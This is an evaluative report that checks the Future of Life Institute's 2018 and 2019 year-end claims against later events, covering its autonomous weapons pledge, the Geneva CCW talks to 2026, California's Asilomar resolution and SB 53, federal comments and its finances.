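# The Future of Life Institute's year-end reviews for 2018 and 2019, checked against later outcomes

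## What the institute said about 2018 and 2019, and its own figures

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from artificial intelligence, nuclear weapons and biotechnology. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and the institute's president, founded it in 2014 with a few others, including the physicist Anthony Aguirre and the psychologist Meia Chita-Tegmark. Elon Musk paid for most of its early grants to AI safety researchers, through a programme that GiveWell put at $10 million in *Future of Life Institute grant*. In 2018 the institute had a core team of six and a budget of about $3 million. In 2021 the programmer Vitalik Buterin made the gift that now serves as its partial endowment.

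Staff and founders of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) looked back on 2018 in a blog post, a podcast, a newsletter and an annual report, and on 2019 in a podcast and a newsletter. Several terms recur in these year-end reviews. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people can do. In 2018 FLI awarded $2 million to ten projects on making AGI safe (the 2018 grants), and in January 2019 it held its Beneficial AGI meeting (the Puerto Rico conference). The Asilomar AI Principles are 23 principles for beneficial AI from FLI's 2017 conference at Asilomar, California. A lethal autonomous weapon selects and attacks human targets without a person deciding on each attack, though the exact definition is in dispute. States discuss such weapons in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The weapons pledge, which FLI organised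 in 2018, is a promise not to take part in or support making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons.

An output is something the institute itself produced or did, an outcome is a later change in the world, and a contribution is the part of an outcome that would not have happened, or not so soon, without the institute. An entry in the Future of Life Institute's annual report, *Making a Difference* (2018), illustrates all three. In August 2018 Ariel Conn of FLI helped organise a UN meeting in Pretoria, where 29 delegates from 20 African countries discussed autonomous weapons and the treaty banning nuclear weapons. The meeting is an output. Two of the countries later signed the treaty, which is an outcome. If either signed because of the meeting, that would be a contribution. The institute printed the two signatures beside the number of delegates but offered no evidence that the meeting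 led to either.

### The six reviews

The first two appeared on 21 December 2018. Conn (2018), in *Planning for Existential Hope*, covered the past year in one paragraph, which listed four successes: the weapons pledge, the 2018 grants, a California resolution supporting the Asilomar principles, and an award to the family of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 dismissed a false warning of American missiles. The rest of her post was about hopes for the future. In the podcast released the same day, the Future of Life Institute's *Existential Hope in 2019 and Beyond* (2018), Conn asked Tegmark and Aguirre about the institute's greatest successes, and Tegmark named the same four. On 8 January 2019 Kumar, in *FLI December, 2018 Newsletter* (2019), added six items, mostly podcasts and web pages, along with a long list of staff talks and an appeal for donations. The annual report came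 last, with a message from Tegmark dated February 2019. It is the only one of the six that includes any financial information.

Less material is available for 2019 than for 2018. On 28 December, FLI's project manager, Lucas Perry, interviewed his colleagues for the team podcast, *Existential Hope in 2020 and Beyond with the FLI Team* (Future of Life Institute, 2019). Kumar (2020) followed on 10 January with a list of highlights in *FLI December, 2019 Newsletter*. No annual report for 2019 has been found, though the institute published reports for 2015, 2017 and 2018, and again from 2022 on, including its *2023 Annual Report* (2025) and *2024 Annual Report* (2026).

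| Year | Main claim | Where FLI made it | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 244 organisations and 3,187 people signed the weapons pledge | All four reviews; exact counts in the annual report | Output |
| 2018 | Ten AGI safety projects won $2 million | All four | Output |
| 2018 | California's legislature endorsed the Asilomar principles | All four | Outcome |
| 2018 | Petrov's family received a $50,000 award | All four | Output |
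| 2018 | KAIST, a South Korean university, backed away from autonomous weapons research after a boycott that FLI assisted | Annual report | Outcome |
| 2018 | The European Parliament drew on FLI's statement or letters in a resolution on autonomous weapons | Newsletter, annual report | Contribution |
| 2018 | Podcasts had 83,000 listens | Annual report | Output |
| 2019 | The Puerto Rico conference took place | Both reviews | Output |
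| 2019 | The biologist Matthew Meselson received the third award | Both | Output |
| 2019 | FLI advised US, European and UN bodies on AI policy | Podcast | Output |
| 2019 | FLI's comments improved a US plan for AI standards | Podcast | Contribution |
| 2019 | Experts with opposed views on autonomous weapons agreed on a roadmap at an FLI workshop | Podcast | Output |
| 2019 | Podcasts had over 200,000 listens | Podcast | Output |

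Kumar listed eight highlights in FLI's January 2020 newsletter. Three are podcast series, and the others are the Puerto Rico conference, a video against autonomous weapons, Meselson's award, a campaign honouring women and a short fiction contest. She listed no policy work and no result from the 2018 grants.

The team podcast, which she linked to, gives a very different impression. Jessica Cussins Newman, an AI policy specialist, told Perry about comments to a European Commission expert group, a US defence advisory board and the US standards agency NIST, and about a briefing at the California legislature. Jared Brown, who handled government affairs, also mentioned a comment on a housing regulation. Such work is hard to list as an achievement because, he said, officials seldom tell advocates why they changed a text. He made an exception for the NIST plan because he had talked to its lead authors.

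The institute's descriptions of the same events also change from one review to the next. Conn called the California text a resolution, and eighteen days later Kumar called it a new law. The annual report describes KAIST as a university that yielded in less than a week. In December 2019, Tucker Davey, a member of the core team, described this as a two-day victory over a South Korean company.

### Aims for 2019, and setbacks

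In the annual report, Tegmark looked forward to three things in 2019: results from the 2018 grants, the launch of "many of the initiatives" from the Puerto Rico conference, and more education and outreach. He gave no numbers or dates for any of them, so they can be compared only loosely with what followed.

Perry mentioned in the Future of Life Institute's team podcast that he was reviewing interim reports on the grants in order to release funds. Nobody on the programme described a finding. The awards were then about seventeen months old, which is early for published research, so the lack of reported findings is only weak evidence against the projects. It does mean that FLI had not reported on its first aim by the end of the year. On the second aim, Aguirre said that some of the conference's ideas had become projects, including his own, while others were "just sitting, gathering dust" because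 there was nobody to carry them out. Neither he nor Perry named a project that had launched. Measured by activity, FLI plainly met its third aim by adding a climate podcast with more than 30 expert guests to its two existing series.

Tegmark and Aguirre expressed other hopes on the Future of Life Institute's 2018 podcast. Aguirre wanted events where people would describe the future they would like, and the 2019 Augmented Intelligence Summit, which he helped organise, was one. Tegmark wanted AI researchers from every major power to converge on shared goals. A year later he was pleased that the Puerto Rico conference had drawn many participants from China, a first for the series, but he also warned that the planet was splitting into eastern and western zones. He had also hoped for work on sharing the economic gains from AI, but the 2019 reviews mention no project on this.

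Tegmark called preparing the conference the institute's largest undertaking of 2018, and Kumar put it first among the highlights of 2019, so adding up the two years' achievements would count it twice.

The annual report is unusual among the six in including things that had gone badly. Tegmark wrote that the CCW effort to limit autonomous weapons had collapsed, along with the Iran nuclear deal and the Reagan-Gorbachev INF treaty on nuclear missiles. He presented all three as failures of the world's wisdom. That seems fair for the Iran deal and the INF treaty, since the institute claimed no part in negotiating either. But FLI had campaigned at the CCW, and Conn had spoken there in August, so a collapse would also have been a setback for FLI's own strategy. Tegmark did not discuss whether that strategy needed changing, and the report lists no failure as the institute's own. Staff were more candid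 in conversation a year later. Aguirre acknowledged neglected projects, and Kirsten Gronlund, who ran the website, conceded that visitors had trouble finding things on it.

### The money

The institute said it spent $3 million in 2018, with 75% going to research and $0 to fundraising. American nonprofits of its size file a yearly tax return, Form 990. The news organisation ProPublica keeps a database of these returns, and its page *Future Of Life Institute* gives the main figures.

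FLI reported expenses of $2,991,793 for 2018, and that total is accurate. It also said all of the money came from donations. Contributions that year were $2,719,565, and reserves from earlier donations covered the difference.

The 75% is plausible, but the summary figures cannot confirm it because they do not divide expenses by purpose. Three quarters of the total is about $2.24 million. The ten awards in the annual report add up to $2,000,036, and the Future of Life Institute wrote that some of the money continued to support research from its first grant round, in 2015. Together these could account for the $2.24 million if FLI paid out nearly all of the new awards in 2018. But Perry was still releasing grant money in 2019, although FLI had reported no liabilities, and so no unpaid grants, at the end of 2018. Perhaps an intermediary held the later instalments, or part of the $2 million left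 FLI's accounts after 2018. If the money left later, research took a smaller share of 2018 spending, unless the older projects made up the difference.

FLI reported no professional fundraising fees in 2018 or 2019, but that line on the form covers only payments to outside fundraisers. It excludes staff time, such as the time spent writing Kumar's newsletter, which ended with a request for donations. FLI also reported no salaries in either year, although it clearly had staff. It may have paid them as contractors. It is unclear which of the annual report's five spending categories includes staff costs, so the institute's statement that it spent "very little on administration" is hard to check.

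FLI's return for 2019 shows that expenses fell by 57%, to $1,278,585, while contributions fell by only about 12%, to $2,382,596. ProPublica's figures put net assets at the end of the year at $2,346,541, nearly double the figure a year earlier. The most likely explanation is innocent, since FLI had no new grant round to pay for and had charged much of the cost of the Puerto Rico conference to 2018. But neither the podcast nor the newsletter that reviewed 2019 mentioned the drop in spending, so donors who relied on them would not have learned of it.

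Musk gave the $2 million for the 2018 grants, equal to two thirds of that year's spending. The institute also thanked Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, and the investor Jaan Tallinn, who sat on FLI's board. The annual report does not mention an audit, but the institute now takes its published figures from independently audited statements.

### The audiences

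FLI counted 83,000 listens for the 20 podcasts it made in 2018, nearly triple the figure for 2017, and Perry gave a total of over 200,000 for 2019. The 2018 average was 4,150 listens an episode, and at that rate 200,000 listens would take about 48 episodes. Twenty regular episodes and a climate series with more than 30 guests could come close to that number, so the audience for a typical episode may hardly have grown. Perry's total may also include listens to episodes from earlier years.

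The largest number in the reviews is the "estimated 70 million views" of *Slaughterbots*, a film from the end of 2017 about swarms of small killer drones. The Future of Life Institute did not explain how it made the estimate, which combines views from several social media platforms. Dozens and perhaps hundreds of organisations had shared the film there. Platforms count views differently, and one person can account for several views. The institute itself mixed up views and viewers. Its summary page gives the number of people who watched Tegmark's TED talk, but the text inside gives the number of views. The 70 million is also a running total since the film's release, so it includes an unknown number of views from 2017.

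Such counts are fair evidence that FLI's material spread. They cannot show who watched, whether it changed anyone's mind, or whether any decision-makers were in the audience. Brown remarked in the reviews that he knew "anecdotally" of leading policymakers and researchers who followed FLI's output, but he named none of them. An account of what even one such reader did next would be better evidence of influence than another million views.

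### What outsiders thought

The fullest published judgement of FLI by a donor predates both years. In March 2016, Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute — General Support* explained a $100,000 grant. Open Philanthropy staff had attended FLI's first Puerto Rico conference, in 2015, and praised the institute's network, values and ability to execute. They thought the conference had led prominent people to take AI safety more seriously. They were much less sure of FLI's work outside AI. Its public writing so far did not seem likely to improve press coverage, and they expected its campaign for divestment from nuclear weapons companies to have little effect on policy. FLI staff reviewed the page before publication, which may have softened it, but it still expresses substantial doubts.

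Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant of $100,000 went mainly towards running a call for technical research proposals, according to Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute — General Support*, and the institute's 2018 grants probably grew out of that call. Open Philanthropy recommended another $250,000 over two years in 2018 and added $100,000 in 2019, both for general support and without a published evaluation. The renewals suggest that it remained satisfied with the institute, but the reasons are unclear.

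According to the 2016 page, Open Philanthropy planned to ask whether any university or other investor had shown signs of considering divestment, which someone could have checked later. In its reviews of 2018, FLI listed a web page on nuclear divestment among the year's achievements but named no investor that had acted on it.

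## Autonomous weapons: what signatories and governments did next

The signatures on the weapons pledge are an output. There are now eight years of evidence on the outcomes, which are whether the signatories kept their word and whether governments moved closer to a ban.

### The wording of the pledge

Signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* promise to "neither participate in nor support" developing, making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons. They also call on governments to pass laws against these weapons, and describe their promise as a stopgap until such laws exist. The pledge doesn't provide for monitoring or penalties, or name anyone to decide what counts as a breach, so a signatory who breaks it risks only embarrassment.

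The pledge's launch announcement, *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge* (Conn, 2018), described a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, target and kill a person when no human makes the final decision. It excluded the drones of the day, which people controlled, and systems that only defend against other weapons. Under this definition, the pledge does not cover a drone that finds its own target and then waits for an operator's approval, even if the operator takes one second to approve. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who had worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, told Conn in the Future of Life Institute's *Six Experts Explain the Killer Robots Debate* that defining the weapons was "sort of the million-dollar question", one that had complicated some very heated arguments at the UN.

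When Tegmark announced the pledge in Stockholm on 18 July 2018, over 160 organisations and 2,400 people had signed it. The podcast with Scharre later that month gave the totals as over 220 and 2,800, and by the end of the year they were 244 and 3,187. Most organisations therefore signed before or just after the launch, and only about two dozen joined in the following five months.

The list is also less impressive than its length suggests, mainly because few of the signatories had any weapons business to give up, since none of the big arms manufacturers signed. FLI's annual report calls the organisations "AI-related", but they include the Sisters of St. Francis and the Colombian Campaign to Ban Land Mines. The published list, which may have changed since 2018, also has small errors. Two companies appear twice, and one entry reads only "founder".

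Google DeepMind signed as an organisation, but its parent companies, Google and Alphabet, did not, and DeepMind's signature did not commit them. DeepMind's three founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, also signed as individuals, as did Jeffrey Dean, who led Google's AI research, and dozens of Google engineers. Elon Musk signed as an individual, and although his entry mentions SpaceX and Tesla, neither company is on the list.

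A chief executive who orders work on a lethal autonomous weapon is participating in its development. If he signed the pledge personally, that order would break it, even if his company had made no such promise. The pledge also still applies when a signatory changes jobs, so Suleyman's now covers his decisions at Microsoft, where he heads AI.

### What the signatories did

In June 2018, a month before the pledge, Google published AI principles that ruled out weapons and other technologies mainly meant to injure people. It dropped that rule in February 2025. Hassabis and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, announced the change in a blog post. They argued that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that supports national security. They also promised human oversight and respect for international law.

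This did not breach the pledge, because Google never signed it and dropping a rule against weapons is different from helping to make them. If anything, the pledge matters more at DeepMind now than it did in 2018, since Google's broader rule is gone. But Hassabis, who signed the pledge, later put his name to the removal of a stricter limit, in a post that did not discuss the pledge.

The word "support" is harder to apply. Google sells AI and cloud services to armed forces, and in 2024 about 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts. On any reasonable reading, the pledge does not cover general office software for a defence ministry, but DeepMind would clearly breach it by knowingly supplying a model to choose human targets without a person's decision. Nothing public shows that this has happened, but outsiders cannot read the contracts, so they cannot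 judge whether DeepMind has complied with this part of the pledge.

Musk's case is more borderline. In February 2026 Bloomberg reported that SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI were competing in a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop swarms of autonomous drones that respond to spoken commands. Musk runs both companies, so his personal promise covers his part in the work even though SpaceX never signed. Whether he broke it depends on what the drones do after the command. They fall outside Conn's definition if an operator names each target, but within it if the operator tells the swarm to clear an area and the software picks the people to attack. His conduct cannot be judged yet from the public reports, and he is not known to have explained how the contest fits with his signature. However, someone who meant to keep well clear of such weapons would probably have stayed out of the contest.

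Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, signed the pledge, and his public record is consistent with it. He was still arguing for a treaty in 2022, in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology. He also wrote that he had been involved in the debate since February 2013, more than five years before he signed. Clearpath Robotics, a Canadian company, would be a better test of whether the pledge changed behavior, because it makes unmanned vehicles that an army might want to arm. But its founder, Ryan Gariepy, had also long opposed such weapons, and at the pledge's launch he spoke of what Clearpath "continues to believe". Signatories like these would very likely have behaved the same way without the pledge. The pledge made a difference only if someone turned down weapons work because of it, and FLI named no such person or company in its reviews.

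Tegmark now seems to expect less of voluntary promises. At the launch, he praised AI leaders for "implementing a policy that politicians have thus far failed to put into effect". In February 2026, the US Department of War gave the AI company Anthropic an ultimatum over its limits on military use. Tegmark responded that people's safety "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy" and asked lawmakers to write the limits into law.

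### The KAIST boycott

Three months before the pledge, FLI assisted with a boycott, which, unlike the pledge, threatened to penalise its target. In February 2018 KAIST, a leading South Korean technical university, opened a centre for AI and defence research with Hanwha Systems, an arms company. The *Korea Times* linked the centre to weapons that could find and destroy targets without human control. On 4 April Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney who later helped to organise the pledge, announced that more than 50 researchers from 30 countries would stop working with KAIST until its president ruled out such weapons.

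KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin, replied almost immediately that the university had no intention of developing lethal autonomous weapons. He listed the centre's subjects as command systems, navigation for unmanned submarines, pilot training, and object tracking and recognition. Walsh called off the boycott on 9 April.

KAIST therefore denied having a plan and did not say that it was giving one up. The Future of Life Institute's annual report said that the university "backtracked" and quoted Shin's promise to do no research "counter to human dignity", but left out that Shin had said he was reaffirming that promise. The denial may not be the whole truth, since object tracking is useful in autonomous weapons as well as in harmless systems, and a university facing public criticism has reason to describe its plans mildly. Walsh treated the statement as a real concession.

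Even so, this is one of FLI's better claims. A named researcher led the boycott with FLI's help, and it clearly produced a public commitment within days, though nobody can show that it stopped a weapon.

Davey told the Future of Life Institute's team podcast that a company had "decided to ditch the project". He may have been thinking of Hanwha, but the researchers had boycotted only the university, KAIST. Davey used the case to argue that boycotts can change the AI, fossil fuel and nuclear weapons industries. But the success at KAIST is weak evidence that a similar boycott would work on Hanwha, because an arms company does not depend on foreign academics for joint papers, visits and reputation as a university does.

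### The European Parliament and Pretoria

Conn spoke at the CCW in Geneva in late August 2018 on behalf of the signatories of the pledge and FLI's earlier open letters. According to FLI's annual report, the European Parliament "as a result" referred to the pledge and the letters in a resolution calling on the UN to ban autonomous weapons.

The Parliament's resolution of 12 September 2018 cites the researchers' letter of 2015, the robotics founders' letter of 2017 and the pledge in its opening list of documents taken into account, which matches the annual report's count of three. The resolution, which has no legal force, mainly urges the EU's foreign policy chief and member governments to work towards negotiations on a binding ban.

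There is much less evidence for the words "as a result". The Parliament gave the pledge's support as 240 organisations and 3,089 people, well above the launch figures, so it was using a more recent count. That count could have come from Conn's speech, FLI's website or another campaign group. The Parliament had already called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons in February 2014, more than a year before the earliest of the three letters. FLI's letters made a modest contribution by giving the members something to cite.

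The annual report has a similar problem with the Pretoria meeting, where it adds that two of the countries "subsequently signed the treaty" banning nuclear weapons. This gives only the order of events, but in a list of accomplishments readers will assume the meeting led to the signatures. An obvious alternative explanation is that the two countries were waiting for the UN signing ceremony in New York in September 2018, where several African states signed. Governments often wait for such occasions. Testing the claim would require knowing which two countries FLI meant, which the report doesn't specify, and whether they had already decided to sign before Pretoria.

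### The 2019 workshop

In 2019 FLI invited opponents and supporters of autonomous weapons to the Tegmarks' house, including some who had publicly argued that such weapons were needed and others who had publicly argued for a ban. Tegmark asked them to write down anything they all agreed would reduce the risk of terrorism or destabilising events. He recalled on the team podcast that he had half expected a blank page.

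*A Path Towards Reasonable Autonomous Weapons Regulation* appeared in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in October 2019. Its authors included Russell and Walsh, who wanted a ban, along with Scharre and the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who thought that autonomous weapons might reduce civilian deaths. They acknowledged in their opening paragraph that the weapons raise serious legal, moral and strategic problems, but that AI might also improve compliance with the laws of war.

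They made five proposals:

- a time-limited moratorium on lethal autonomous weapons aimed at people, with possible exceptions
- guiding principles for human involvement in the use of force
- protocols or technical means to prevent accidental escalation
- measures to keep the weapons from criminals, terrorists and rogue states
- research on reducing harm to civilians and complying with the laws of war

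Tegmark correctly counted five sets of recommendations on the podcast. Emilia Javorsky, who worked on autonomous weapons at FLI, counted four. She left out the principles for human involvement, which is odd because human control is central to the dispute.

No government is known to have adopted the moratorium. The closest thing to an adopted proposal is a set of eleven guiding principles, including human responsibility for the use of weapons, that the CCW's members endorsed in November 2019. But government experts had drafted ten of them by August 2018, before the workshop took place, so the roadmap cannot have been their source. FLI can fairly claim the participants' agreement as an output, and a surprising one given how far apart Arkin and Russell had been. But the participants had no power to commit any state, and the states that most needed persuading were not at the workshop.

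### The Geneva talks, 2018 to 2026

Tegmark was wrong to say in the annual report that the CCW effort "collapsed" in 2018. The talks that August disappointed campaigners by ending without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, but in November the members agreed to continue in 2019, with seven days of meetings instead of ten. The eleven principles followed, and Sauer reported in *Stepping back from the brink* that Germany called them a "politically binding regulation", while campaigners complained that diplomacy was moving too slowly. Russia saw no need for new law because it believed states could deal with any concerns by applying existing law faithfully.

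The United States also opposed a treaty. Bergstrom (2019) argued against this position in *The United States should drop its opposition to a killer robot treaty*. In 2021 the United States proposed a non-binding code of conduct instead. Russell wrote that the two countries had together prevented any discussion of a binding instrument. They could do so because the CCW decides by consensus, which gives every member a veto.

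Support for some kind of rules still grew. Conn counted 26 countries in favour of some type of ban in April 2018, and Common Dreams (2022) reported that 70 countries backed internationally agreed rules in October 2022. The two totals are not directly comparable, since a country can want agreed rules without wanting a ban. Human Rights Watch proposed leaving the CCW to negotiate elsewhere, as states had done for landmines and cluster munitions. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI described similar pressure from several sides after a decade of talks.

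In September 2026 an expert group of the CCW agreed on a text after several years of work. The Netherlands, which chaired the group, welcomed the text as a significant breakthrough, according to The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026). The text went to the review conference that opened in Geneva on 16 November, where all 128 member states had to agree on the next step.

At the conference's mid-point, Stop Killer Robots, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, counted more than three quarters of the members on the side of binding law. Most of these states wanted to negotiate a protocol by 2028, and about a dozen preferred a one-year deadline. The campaigner Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, described how they gave ground:

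| Stage | What was on the table |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates understood |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", with its legal force left open |
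| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with no mention of prohibitions |

Løvold wants a treaty and blames Russia and the United States for the outcome, but his account of the final wording is consistent with that of the conference president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni. Thöni confirmed in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) that some countries, which he did not name, had objected to "negotiate" and settled for "elaborate". A Swissinfo report reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) also placed the United States among the opponents of a mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

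The experts now have until 2028 to draft the instrument. They must also recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. The Swiss foreign ministry called the mandate a significant step forward. Tegmark called the result "an empty agreement", and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

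Tegmark's verdict is a little too harsh, as his verdict on 2018 was. Earlier groups discussed principles and possible elements of an instrument, while this group has to write the instrument. But Russia and the United States can still take back anything they gave up, because either can refuse a binding text in 2028.

FLI's own contribution in these eight years is also hard to identify. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in 2013, before FLI existed, and the Red Cross and dozens of governments have also pressed for rules. FLI added well-known scientists to that coalition, which may have helped win over governments that were already sympathetic. The obstacle has been a few military powers with a veto. Human Rights Watch advises the majority to write a treaty outside the CCW, which would avoid the veto but would not bind countries that don't join.

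## Legislation and government consultations: what the texts show

FLI had many allies in Geneva, so its role in those talks is hard to isolate. Its role is much clearer in California, where lawmakers endorsed a document from FLI's 2017 conference.

### California's resolution

Kevin Kiley, a Republican member of the State Assembly, introduced Assembly Concurrent Resolution 215 on 5 April 2018. According to its annual report, the Future of Life Institute worked with him to develop it. Kiley told the news site Techwire that lawmakers had so far considered AI only "in a fairly limited and narrow way". He also pointed out that the heads of AI at Facebook, Google and Apple had signed the Asilomar principles.

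The California Legislature's resolution, *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), is mostly a preamble that reprints the principles in full. In the operative part, the Legislature expresses support for them as "guiding values" for developing AI and making public policy about it. The resolution's only instruction is for the Assembly's chief clerk to send copies to Kiley.

No legislator voted against the resolution. Open States' legislative database page *ACR 215* (2018) lists votes of 10–0 and 5–0 in committee and 39–0 in the Senate on 30 August. It has no count for the Assembly, which adopted the resolution in June, but more than 60 Assembly members were co-authors. FLI's annual report understated this support as "39 CA reps", which covers only the senators.

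A unanimous vote means less, however, when the measure costs nothing and binds nobody. Legislators also use concurrent resolutions to recognise events such as Infrastructure Week, an example given in Capitol Weekly's *Resolutions used in the California Legislature*. Under the state constitution, the Legislature can make law only by passing a bill, which then goes to the governor. A resolution never reaches the governor. The California Supreme Court explained in 1984, when it struck a balanced-budget initiative from the ballot, that resolutions express the views of the body that adopts them.

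Conn was therefore right to call ACR 215 a resolution in December 2018, and the newsletter and annual report were wrong to call it a "new law". FLI's staff knew that it was not binding, since their article *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), published the day after the Senate vote, said that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations". The mistake may have been innocent, because California files adopted resolutions with the Secretary of State and gives them chapter numbers, as it does with statutes. But a donor who read about a new law would reasonably have assumed that someone had to comply with it.

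FLI's contribution to this resolution is easier to establish than its contribution to anything else in the reviews. Without the Asilomar conference there would have been no principles to endorse, and FLI helped with the text. Kumar also recorded that Jessica Cussins testified for FLI before a State Senate committee in August 2018, the month the Senate's judiciary committee approved the resolution.

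### What the principles ask for

The principles fall into three groups. Five concern research, for example that teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and that investment in AI should come with money for research on making it beneficial. Thirteen concern ethics and values, for example that it should be possible to find out why an AI system caused harm, that people should choose whether to delegate decisions to AI, and that countries should avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. The last five concern longer-term issues, such as planning for catastrophic or existential risks in proportion to their expected impact, strictly controlling systems that improve or copy themselves, and developing superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity.

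Nearly all of these principles use "should". Three use "must", but even those don't specify who has to act or how to judge compliance. A company could endorse the principle against cutting corners and then release a model after a week of testing, and nobody could prove from the wording that it had broken its promise.

FLI described the signatories in August 2018 as more than 3,800 "AI researchers and experts", including the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt. The Legislature's preamble listed more than 1,200 leading AI researchers among the signatories that March, so most of the signatories probably came from other fields.

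On the Future of Life Institute's team podcast in December 2019, Tegmark complained about "ethics washing", meaning talking about AI ethics to avoid rules. Companies could use the Asilomar principles in the same way, though he didn't apply the term to them. Research leaders at Google DeepMind, Facebook, Apple and OpenAI had endorsed the principles without taking on any duty that an outsider could check.

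The broad wording probably also helped the principles pass the Legislature. Jared Brown of FLI said on the same podcast that he wanted to remove the stigma from discussing existential risk, which still struck policymakers as "obscure and weird". The 2018 vote served that aim, because a state legislature endorsed a text covering existential risk and superintelligence with no votes against. However, nobody knows how many of the legislators had read principle 21, which deals with existential risk.

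### The line to SB 53

California now has a binding law on some of the same risks. SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. All of these developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and those with revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

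The legislative record traces SB 53 to other sources. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), as Senator Scott Wiener introduced it that January, names only the governor's working group on advanced AI models as a source of ideas. Governor Gavin Newsom set up that group after vetoing SB 1047, Wiener's stricter 2024 bill. The California Senate Rules Committee's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), an analysis for senators before the final vote, lists SB 1047 as the only earlier measure. *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a separate analysis by staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists SB 1047, the working group and the EU's AI Act as inspirations.

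Principle 21 concerns planning for catastrophic risks, and SB 53 requires companies to publish such plans. But by 2025 the idea was common in company policies, European law and scientific reports, so this resemblance is poor evidence that SB 53 derives from ACR 215. FLI was one of dozens of organisations the Senate listed as supporting SB 53, but three other groups sponsored the bill.

Events in 2023 also suggest that the resolution had had little effect. Josh Hoover, a Republican who had been Kiley's chief of staff, introduced a near copy, ACR 96. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023) that using the principles in policy decisions could help protect Californians. They listed no supporting organisations, not even FLI. The Assembly adopted ACR 96 by 74–0, but the last step listed in Open States' *ACR 96* (2023)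 is its referral to the Senate's judiciary committee on 23 August.

The same day, the Secretary of State filed another resolution, the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence* (2023). Lawmakers backed the principles in the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and committed to examining and implementing them. They had made no such commitment to the Asilomar principles in ACR 215 five years earlier.

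### The federal plan for AI standards

In February 2019 President Trump ordered NIST, the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, to plan how the government should take part in setting AI standards. NIST invited comments that spring, published a draft in July and finished the plan in August. Brown coordinated FLI's advocacy with other organisations. He said on FLI's team podcast that he knew "for a fact" the advocacy had improved the plan, and that he could see its effect in the final text.

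Comparing the president's order, NIST's draft, FLI's comments and the final plan can test a claim like this. A passage in the final plan supports Brown's claim if FLI asked for it and it was missing from both the order and the draft. The support is stronger if nobody else asked for the same thing.

Brown named no such passage. Given FLI's interests, the natural place to look is the plan's treatment of safety and trustworthiness. NIST listed nine areas in which AI needed standards, including safety, risk management and trustworthiness, and recommended research on how to build trustworthiness into standards. But Trump's order had already asked for standards to support "reliable, robust, and trustworthy" systems, so FLI can't take credit for the theme, though it could have influenced more specific wording. Technology companies, trade associations and other research groups also sent comments,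 and Brown's partners presumably wanted much the same as FLI, so they would share the credit for any match.

Brown's account is still some evidence, since he had spoken to the plan's lead authors. FLI probably improved some passages. It is unclear how much those changes mattered, because the plan guided federal agencies' work and placed no duties on companies.

### The housing rule

American law allows people to challenge a housing policy that harms one group, such as a race, more than others, even if nobody intended to discriminate. Lawyers call this unequal effect disparate impact. In August 2019 the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed new defences for landlords and lenders whose decisions relied on an algorithm. A defendant could show that the algorithm's inputs weren't stand-ins for race or another protected trait, that a recognised outside company maintained the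 model, or that a neutral expert had validated it.

FLI objected to the effect on the person using the algorithm. Brown gave the example of a bank officer who thinks an applicant deserves a loan when the algorithm recommends refusal. If the officer follows the algorithm, the bank has legal protection. If she overrules it, she risks being sued, so she will stop overruling it even when she can see it is wrong. Brown concluded that HUD was in danger of "moving too quickly" in protecting these systems. This is a good argument, and it applies even to accurate models, since they also make mistakes about individuals.

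HUD dropped the three defences from its final rule in September 2020, saying it was too early to deal with algorithms so directly, which is close to Brown's point about speed. But HUD had received some 45,000 comments, many from opponents of the whole proposal, and Brown said that many other groups had pointed out the same flaws. In the summer of 2020, several large banks that stood to benefit from the rule also asked HUD to hold off. FLI's comment was at most a small part of this pressure, and Brown didn't claim that it had changed the rule.

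The critics did not get everything they wanted from the final rule either. HUD added a defence for policies meant to predict an outcome, which might have covered many scoring models. The rule never took effect, because a federal judge in Massachusetts blocked it in October 2020, a day before it was due to start. In 2023 the Biden administration restored the 2013 rule, which has no special defence for algorithms.

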